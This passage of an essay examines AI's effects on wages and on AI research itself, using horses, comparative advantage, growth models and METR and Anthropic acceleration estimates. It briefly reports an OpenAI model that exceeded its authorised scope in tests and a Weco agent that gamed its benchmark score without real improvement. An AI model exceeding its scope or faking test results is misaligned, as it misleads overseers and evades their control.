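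Critics also object that people differ from horses in important ways. Leontief himself wrote that people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", and he proposed a shorter working week along with income support. He pointed out that the average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, reject the idea that people are likely to share the horse's fate. According to the summary in Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies*, their reasons are that people have social skills and common sense and can use politics to protect themselves.

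Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can also own the machines that do their work. A person with enough shares in an AI company could live well without a wage. But most households depend on wages and own few shares, so the possibility of ownership offers most workers little reassurance and makes it important who owns the machines.

The fall in the horse population has no direct parallel for people, because owners bred horses for work and then stopped, so the comparison is about demand for labour. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein extends it to resources. He says people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land forever to grow their feed. He fears that AI systems with their own goals would likewise have strong reasons to put the resources we need to other uses. His argument concerns AI that people no longer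 control, and it depends on assumptions about AI's goals that can't be justified by the fall in horse numbers.

### Would comparative advantage protect workers?

Many economists reply to Leontief with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its lead can't be the same in every task. AI should then concentrate on the work where its lead is greatest, and people should do the rest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that most workers would therefore still have useful tasks, however capable robots became.

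*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this didn't save horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but its lead is bigger in hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor is free for a fifth of a day and can haul another 10 ton-miles. So the horse is useful, and its day's work is worth whatever a customer pays for those 10 ton-miles.

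But if 10 ton-miles sell for less than a day's feed and care for the horse, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage guarantees that the horse can do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to keep the horse alive.

Horse feed got cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. That slowed the decline of horses but didn't stop it, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmer's time didn't get similarly cheaper. A commenter adds that horses probably also became less productive, since towns rebuilt their roads for cars. An office worker could become less productive in a similar way if most colleagues were AI systems that exchanged messages thousands of times faster than a person could read them.

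When applied to AI, the comparative advantage argument depends on computing power staying scarce. If chips are limited, using them for bookkeeping takes them away from more valuable work, such as designing drugs. A human bookkeeper frees up chips and can earn up to the value of what those chips do instead. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to people finding it worthwhile to trade with ants. As chips become more plentiful and AI needs fewer of them for each task, the value of the chips the bookkeeper frees up falls. Her wage could then fall below what she needs to live on, even if she still had a comparative advantage in bookkeeping.

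### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh study how wages change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. This is broader than advanced AI because it includes physical work. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the tasks that need the least first.

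They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep up |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output ends up growing by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and output takes off sooner |
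| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the simulations, wages collapse while some tasks still need people. The simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery for every unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work at any automated task. Workers therefore provide 1 / 5.6, or about 18%, of the economy's capacity to work. While more than 18% of tasks need a person, workers are scarce and employers pay extra for them. If automation pushes the share of tasks that need a person below 18% and the amount of machinery hasn't changed, there are more workers than those tasks can use. The rest have to do work that machines can also do, for what it would cost to use a machine, which lowers everyone's pay.

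Investment has the opposite effect. If the amount of machinery doubled, workers would provide only about 10% of the capacity, and automation could reach 90% of tasks before workers stopped being scarce. Wages thus depend on whether automation or investment is faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that wages may fall if automation is too quick, even if it never reaches every task. The bout-of-automation scenario resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, in which wages also didn't rise until capital caught up.

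With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level. That number is an illustration, since they took the 5 and 20 years from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, and the 18% threshold follows from the amount of machinery they chose to start with. Wages also do worse if production needs something nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals. When they give such a resource a 10% share of income, wages peak after about ten years and eventually fall even under business as usual.

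A society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that with enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but would reduce output by a growing amount.

### Work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers the end of the process, assuming that we know how to do all useful work with computers and the machines they control, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

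He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. His examples of bottleneck work include food and energy production, science and national security. Supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because human labour alone couldn't expand fast enough. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computers have more valuable uses.

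Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. In Ricardo's textbook example, two countries trade two goods and at least one specialises. But if one country is much larger, the larger country produces both goods and sets the prices, and AI plays the role of the larger country in Restrepo's model.

People in this economy still earn wages, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. This limit applies to supplementary work too. If human designers charged more than the computing cost of a design, clients would switch to AI. Output keeps growing with computing power but wages don't, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

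Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as they used to. A competitive economy wouldn't leave them worse off than that, because if it did, moving them into the zone would increase output.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two start from different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, and his proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Korinek and Suh begin with workers who already earn much more because of the machinery around them. After the collapse, those workers earn exactly what they could produce with no machines. So a zone without AI protects today's living standards only if the people in it can still afford today's tractors, power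 stations and land. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to make many of them more plentiful.

His own figures suggest that labour's share might take a long time to vanish. He puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023, and a human brain at somewhere between 10^15 and 10^18. On those numbers, all the world's computers could match at most a million brains, and capacity would need to grow at least 8,000-fold, or 13 doublings, to match 8 billion. But an AI system doesn't have to simulate a brain to translate a letter or check an invoice. Many office tasks already need so little computing power that its scarcity does little to protect the people who do them.

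The effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually as chips get cheaper, and people have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each task, a breakthrough can eliminate someone's work almost at once. People whose skills are still a bottleneck earn large premiums until machines can do the last of their tasks, when their pay drops suddenly. The weavers' experience was closer to this pattern, though their pay took years to fall.

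### How much AI can do on its own

None of these models shows how close AI is to doing all cognitive tasks. One measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before an AI model fails at it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

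This is very fast progress, but a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most jobs. Suppose a task takes a person 12 hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes 2 hours. If the person has to redo every failure, the task still takes 8 hours of human time on average (2 + 0.5 × 12), a saving of one third. If AI gets it right 95% of the time, the average falls to 2.6 hours, 2 of which are spent checking. Beyond that, improving the model saves very little time until people trust it enough to check less.

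Companies are still some way from that point. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The same month, OpenAI shelved the release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters). Employers can't simply hand over a job even to a very capable system if it might do things nobody asked for.

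Unlike much office work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite result. In an office, a manager may not know what she wants until she sees a draft, and a colleague may have necessary information that isn't written down.

### What still needs a person

AI can outperform people on one task without being able to replace them in their jobs. *Closer to Language than Steam* describes a 2018 trial in which AI checked confidentiality agreements with 94% accuracy, compared with an average of 85% for 20 experienced lawyers, and took 26 seconds instead of 92 minutes. Law firms still employ plenty of lawyers. Checking a standard contract is a small part of the job, and clients also want advice from someone they can hold responsible for it.

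In most countries, only a licensed doctor can prescribe many medicines and only a judge can send someone to prison. AI can draft the prescription or the judgment, but a person has to sign it. As long as voters want to keep them, these rules protect a job more firmly than any skill does. But they may not protect many jobs if good software lets one doctor handle as many prescriptions as ten do now.

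Social skills look like a weaker defence against automation than they did when Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered Leontief. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Restrepo expects AI to make up for its lack of human touch through sheer effort. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy.

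Most probably wouldn't, but parents want their child to get well, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who provides the treatment. In other cases, the person is part of what people are paying for. Fans watch human chess players although computers have been stronger for decades, and a prayer from a machine may not count as a prayer. Horses still have some work for a similar reason, since people who watch the Derby want to see horses race. The number of horses in America has recovered somewhat since 1960, with horses now kept as companions and athletes, but it is still far lower than in 1920.

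Physical work is a much larger refuge. Electricians, nurses, cooks and builders work with their hands in conditions that keep changing. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to us but takes a machine a great deal of computation, while the reverse is true of arithmetic. If AI took over most cognitive work and robots lagged behind, these workers might do well at first, because people in a richer economy would want more houses and more care. But former accountants and programmers could compete for these jobs and push down pay, as newcomers to handloom weaving did. Electricians would be better protected than warehouse workers, because their trade takes years to learn and usually requires a licence.

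## What changes when machines do research

Researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so AI could replace all of them without much effect on employment. But research is the cognitive work that produces new technologies, including AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to still better AI, progress could accelerate in a way that seems to have no precedent, although parts of that loop are quite old.

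### Older technologies that improved themselves

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Engines like it let miners dig deeper for coal, which the engines burned. James Watt's better engine needed a rounder cylinder than most workshops could make, but the ironmaster John Wilkinson could make one with a boring machine he had invented. Of the first two commercial Watt engines, one drained a coal mine and the other blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's ironworks.

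Engineers have long used accurate lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes. Since the 1980s they have also relied on computers to design chips, because nobody could place millions of transistors by hand, and the new chips then run the software for designing the next ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if "recursive self-improvement" just means a technology contributing to its own improvement, it could describe almost any technology in human history.

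None of these loops led to runaway growth, because people still had to supply the ideas. Watt thought of the separate condenser, which made his engine much cheaper to run, while on a walk in 1765, and extra pumping would not have produced it. The number of people with the training and time to come up with such ideas grew slowly.

Before industrialisation, one loop did produce more thinkers. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Michael Kremer, whose population figures Garfinkel questioned, used this loop to explain why growth might speed up as the world economy got bigger. The loop was slow because a new thinker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and it broke down when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

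### The invention of a method of invention

In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders had learned how to cross inbred lines to get a high-yielding variety for a particular soil and climate. They had to repeat the work for each region, so farmers in Alabama got suitable seed about a decade after farmers in Iowa.

In 2018, Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied this idea to AI, arguing that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, might have its largest effect as a new general method of invention. In biology, for example, experimenters took about half a century to work out the shapes of some 200,000 proteins. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million.

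But microscopes, industrial laboratories and computers were also methods of invention, and none of them led to runaway economic growth. They made researchers more productive without increasing their number. Economists use a simple equation to show why that difference matters.

### The idea equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed this version in 1995:

yearly increase in A = c × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology.
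- L is the number of researchers.
- c is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. It is probably below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is above zero if past discoveries make new ones easier, and below zero if the easy discoveries have gone.

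Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction gets bigger as knowledge accumulates. Growth can stay steady only if the top gets bigger at the same rate, which means that L has to keep rising. If researchers increase by n a year and knowledge grows by g a year, the two rates match when λ × n = (1 − φ) × g, so:

g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

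Suppose λ is 0.5, φ is 0 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Knowledge then grows by 2% a year in the long run (0.5 × 4% / 1). If the number of researchers stopped rising, they would still make discoveries, but the growth rate of knowledge would gradually fall towards zero.

A method of invention like hybrid corn raises c. In this example, doubling c would at first double growth to 4% a year. But as A rose faster, each further percentage gain would take more work, and growth would gradually fall back to 2%. Technology would end up permanently twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, much as Baily and colleagues' light bulb raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate.

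### When technology supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI does the research, and the amount of research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology. We can write this as L = k × A, where k is a constant, and put it into the equation:

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent, λ + φ. If it is less than 1, growth slows as A rises, even though the supply of researchers is growing too. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is more than 1, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and growth accelerates without limit.

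This table gives one example on each side of the line, with values of c and k for which the first doubling of A takes two years.

| | λ = 0.5, φ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 1 year |
| Tenth doubling | 9.5 years | 5 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 49 years | 10 years |

On the left, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, while on the right each takes 16% less time. The times on the right never add up to more than 12.6 years, however many doublings we include, so the equation gives infinite knowledge by then. As with the infinite output in Roodman's model, something outside the equation would have to stop the process first.

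In Kremer's population loop, technology increases the supply of thinkers by supporting more people. Machines that do research would also increase that supply, but for the first time it could grow within days, because a company with spare chips can start another copy of a trained model almost at once.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research effort has to keep rising to maintain the pace of progress. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster.

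We can also use these figures to estimate which side of the threshold a field is on, by dividing the growth rate of its technology (g) by the growth rate of its research effort (n). The formula for human researchers can be rearranged as g / n = λ / (1 − φ), so as long as φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. For the American economy, the ratio is about a third, well below 1. For chips it is about 5, because transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%.

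Progress in chips did not keep accelerating, as a ratio of 5 might suggest it should have, because research effort did not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. Faster computers took over parts of the design work, but companies still had to hire more engineers for the rest. A field can have excellent returns to research and still grow steadily if its products don't do the research.

AI research may also be above the line, but the estimates vary widely. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it improves 3- to 10-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If overall research effort tripled each year, the ratio would be between 1 (ln 3 / ln 3) and 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3). AI progress has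 been fast partly because the companies have increased their research effort at a rate they can't sustain for long.

### Experiments and computing power

The idea equation has only one kind of research input, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and for training models it never released.

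One formula for combining the two inputs comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI made research labour four times as productive and computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), not four times. A similar correction could put us below the threshold for accelerating growth. In the right-hand column of the table above, multiplying λ by 0.55 would reduce it from 0.75 to 0.41. That would bring λ + φ down to 0.91, and growth would slow.

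The limit would be even tighter if research needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions. Nobody knows how far one can replace the other, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, the main attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Better AI might waste fewer experiments, but it might also produce more ideas to test.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. It should help most where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making a calculation run faster. Some of these improvements are limited. If software already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, researchers can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easy part is finished and the part AI can't help with becomes the bottleneck.

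Some of each improvement is also lost between one generation of AI and the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much of each gain in ability carries over into faster research, how quickly further gains get harder, and how long each cycle takes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and loss. This is plausible, but large human organisations also duplicate a lot of work and still make progress.

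Outside AI research, physical processes add further delays. An AI system might design a hundred promising drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether patients who took them lived longer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop of AI improving AI requires only narrow abilities. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI without growth in the wider economy accelerating as much, even if firms adopted new technology immediately.

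### What AI does in research so far

AI companies now report that their models do much of the work of building new models. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, September 2026). But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Even if Claude's 26% took no time, the whole would go only about a third faster (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35) unless AI also sped up the rest.

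OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI's next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI has improved most at well-defined tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had more or less mastered the test.

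Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome. Two cases prove little, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the study tests whether experts accept the finished research, which the companies' figures mostly leave out.

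Reliable checking is also a problem for systems that improve their own software. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of work on self-improvement, describes a July experiment by the start-up Weco. One AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that engineers had refined for two years. But some of the improvements along the way were fake, because the agent had found ways to score well without making the program faster. People still chose the goal, the tests and the budget.

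When AI does more of the work, checking that work can become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

### Has AI research sped up?

Anthropic has set a threshold for extra precautions, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company said it had not reached this point, although AI was already speeding up its work a good deal. A confidential version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two.

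METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

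This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has serious weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so nobody outside can check the reasoning properly. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

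Staff members' own estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal polls estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain in research labour would make progress almost four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), even with no extra computing power. METR's estimate is about half that, so either the staff overestimated their gains or the other bottlenecks limit progress more than the formula assumes.

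### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It ruled out one obvious alternative explanation, because the computing power Anthropic used for training had not been growing any faster than before. Tadepalli replied later in November that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their extra ideas. With this included, he estimates that AI's share is below 50%.

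Suppose AI doubles research labour, and the company doubles the computing power for experiments to match. On Greenblatt's formula, progress then doubles, whereas the extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). This difference matters for runaway growth because copying a model is easy, while more chips require money, factories and electricity. That holds even if the company bought the chips because of AI, and AI therefore arguably deserves credit for both. Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, so the company's actual spending on experiments would be a better test of it.

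Even a speed-up entirely due to AI wouldn't show that progress had become self-sustaining. A feedback loop below the self-sustaining threshold still amplifies the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips, but it can't keep accelerating without them. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the threshold using an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. To reach the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of AI agents that write code, the actual gain has been about 9%.

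That would put AI below the line in the summer of 2026, with the gap closing. But the 9% comes partly from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are unreliable. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November report also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further within a year, though its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and weren't confident.

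thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation from these findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. But an extrapolation from about one year of faster progress can't distinguish a growth spurt from the start of a runaway. Both would look the same at this stage.

### A difference in degree, so far

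The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that, at the end of November 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The models at Anthropic worked mainly as assistants. In this respect AI still resembles the software that helps engineers design chips. It differs from earlier self-reinforcing technologies in degree, because it does far more of the work, including some that used to need a trained researcher's judgement.

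Advanced AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies once the supply of people no longer limited research, even if the result were just a few years of faster progress. Every earlier technology that helped improve itself depended on human thinkers, whose number could grow only over generations. If AI did all of a researcher's work, anyone with enough chips could add researchers. The equation for human research, in which long-run growth depends on how fast L grows, would no longer apply. But growth would not necessarily keep accelerating, because λ + φ could still be below 1 or the supply of chips could limit it.

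Cunningham and his co-authors define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Nobody can observe this yet, because AI companies have kept hiring people and buying chips. The clearest sign would be a company whose progress kept accelerating for several years after it stopped hiring and buying chips.

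## How much a few past cases can tell us

Humanity has been through few major technological changes, so their good outcomes are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. People still use earlier technologies to predict how the arrival of AI will turn out, often by arguing that humanity has survived every such change before, even though no earlier technology could have done all of a researcher's work.

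### Five survivals

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* lists five great transitions: farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, telecommunications and computing. Suppose we count each one as a survival, because humanity came through it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula in the 18th century, now called the rule of succession, that turns such a record into a probability:

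chance that the next case goes well = (good outcomes so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

With five good outcomes in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a (5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the sixth goes well. The chance that it goes badly is about 14%.

The rule first treats every possible success rate, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Each good outcome makes high rates more credible relative to low ones, but five cases aren't enough to rule out fairly low rates. If every transition had a 13% chance of ending in disaster, five in a row would still avoid it about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.5).

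The answer also depends on which cases we count:

| Cases counted as survivals | Number | Chance that the next one goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons alone | 1 | 33% |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 25% |
| The five transitions above | 5 | 14% |
| The general purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues list | 16 | 6% |

There are arguments for using each row. Farming and industry are the only two changes that most people put in the top rank. The list of sixteen provides more data but includes lean production, which nobody considered a threat to civilisation. One could also argue that surviving a technology counts as evidence only if that technology could have killed everyone. Bronze could not have, so surviving it is no evidence of how well humanity handles technologies that could. On that view, nuclear weapons may be the only real test so far, and that test is still going on.

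The rule assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, so none of these percentages is an estimate of the danger from AI. A driver who has safely crossed five bridges in a car has learned very little about crossing a sixth in a 40-tonne lorry. People disagree about whether AI is the same kind of thing as the five past transitions, and counting those transitions can't settle it. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI belongs with them and otherwise treats it as a new kind of thing with no record. With no past cases, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of a bad outcome, so the combined chance is 32% (0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 50%). More than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the record doesn't apply.

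Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given about 5,000 years of sunrises, then remarked that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why the sun rises. The rule is for people who know only the count. We know a good deal about why power looms ruined weavers and why electric motors took decades to raise productivity, and that knowledge is more useful than the number of cases.

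"Survival" also depends on whose survival we mean. Humanity survived metalworking and steam, but the Mycenaean palaces did not outlast the Bronze Age, and the Crow lost their independence to an industrial power. Japan would be on a fairly short list of societies that first met industrial technology in the hands of foreigners and kept control of their own affairs.

### How the cases got onto the list

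We count farming, steam and electricity as great technologies because we know how they turned out. A forecaster can't know how a new technology will turn out, and many that once looked just as promising came to little. In the 1960s the American aviation authority expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only fourteen Concordes ever entered airline service. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) mentions hydrogen cars, flying cars and moon bases as other things experts wrongly thought were about to arrive.

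Suppose that over two centuries experts compared 50 inventions to steam or electricity, and five deserved the comparison. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that early excitement is always justified, when it was justified one time in ten. Nobody has made a proper count, so we don't know the real proportion.

AI itself was once among the technologies that fell short of expectations. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984 that overconfidence could lead to a backlash and an "AI winter" in which nobody could get funding. A winter began about five years later. AI is now so widely used that it is unlikely to disappear as the supersonic airliner did, so past failures no longer give much reason to expect a complete flop. They are still relevant to claims that AI will match the Industrial Revolution, because a useful and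 popular technology can still stall well short of that.

Selection also distorts political forecasts. Transformer predicts from the history of printing and industrialisation that the backlash against AI will fail. But we study printing and the factory as transitions because they spread, which means that opposition to them failed. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land, largely because people hated the sonic booms, and in 1978 Austrians voted not to open a completed nuclear power station. Any estimate of the chances that a backlash against AI will succeed should include cases like these, though they don't show that it will.

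Even a well-known rule of thumb about technology has this flaw. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law describes railways and the internet quite well, but not the airship, whose admirers overestimated its long-run effects too.

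### Only survivors can count

A different bias affects arguments about catastrophe. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron recalls that Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and points out that they have not.

The Committee's warning was conditional on war breaking out. No war between the great powers has broken out since, so the prediction is untested. If it had come true, no economists would have survived to write about it. Whether the chance of nuclear destruction between 1946 and 2026 was 1% or 50%, anyone alive in 2026 to look back would find that it hadn't happened.

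Some philosophers therefore conclude that we can't infer anything about how high the risk was from a record of survival. Others think this goes too far. John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that all of them have missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low, though how much is still in dispute.

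We can avoid most of the dispute by looking at near misses, which leave survivors to report them. A few near misses are better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than eighty years without one. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it.

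For the older transitions, this bias affects which accounts survive more than how many cases we can count, because a technology like the power loom could not have wiped everyone out. Makrehchi argues that societies absorbed every past shock, including the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Old World and the New after 1492. Makrehchi acknowledges the massive demographic shifts but says that evolving states and markets absorbed them. Those states and markets were mainly European. By some estimates, nine in ten of the people living in the Americas died over the century or so after 1492, mostly from diseases that Europeans had brought.

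### Comforting endings

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks that when people feel uncertain, they choose historical analogies partly because they already know the ending and like it, although they seldom say so. For example, fascism was defeated, and the rivals in the nuclear arms race managed to control it. Such analogies are more comforting when nobody says outright that things will end well, because saying so would invite an argument. Tooze asks whether we would use these analogies so lightly if the stories had truly nightmarish endings.

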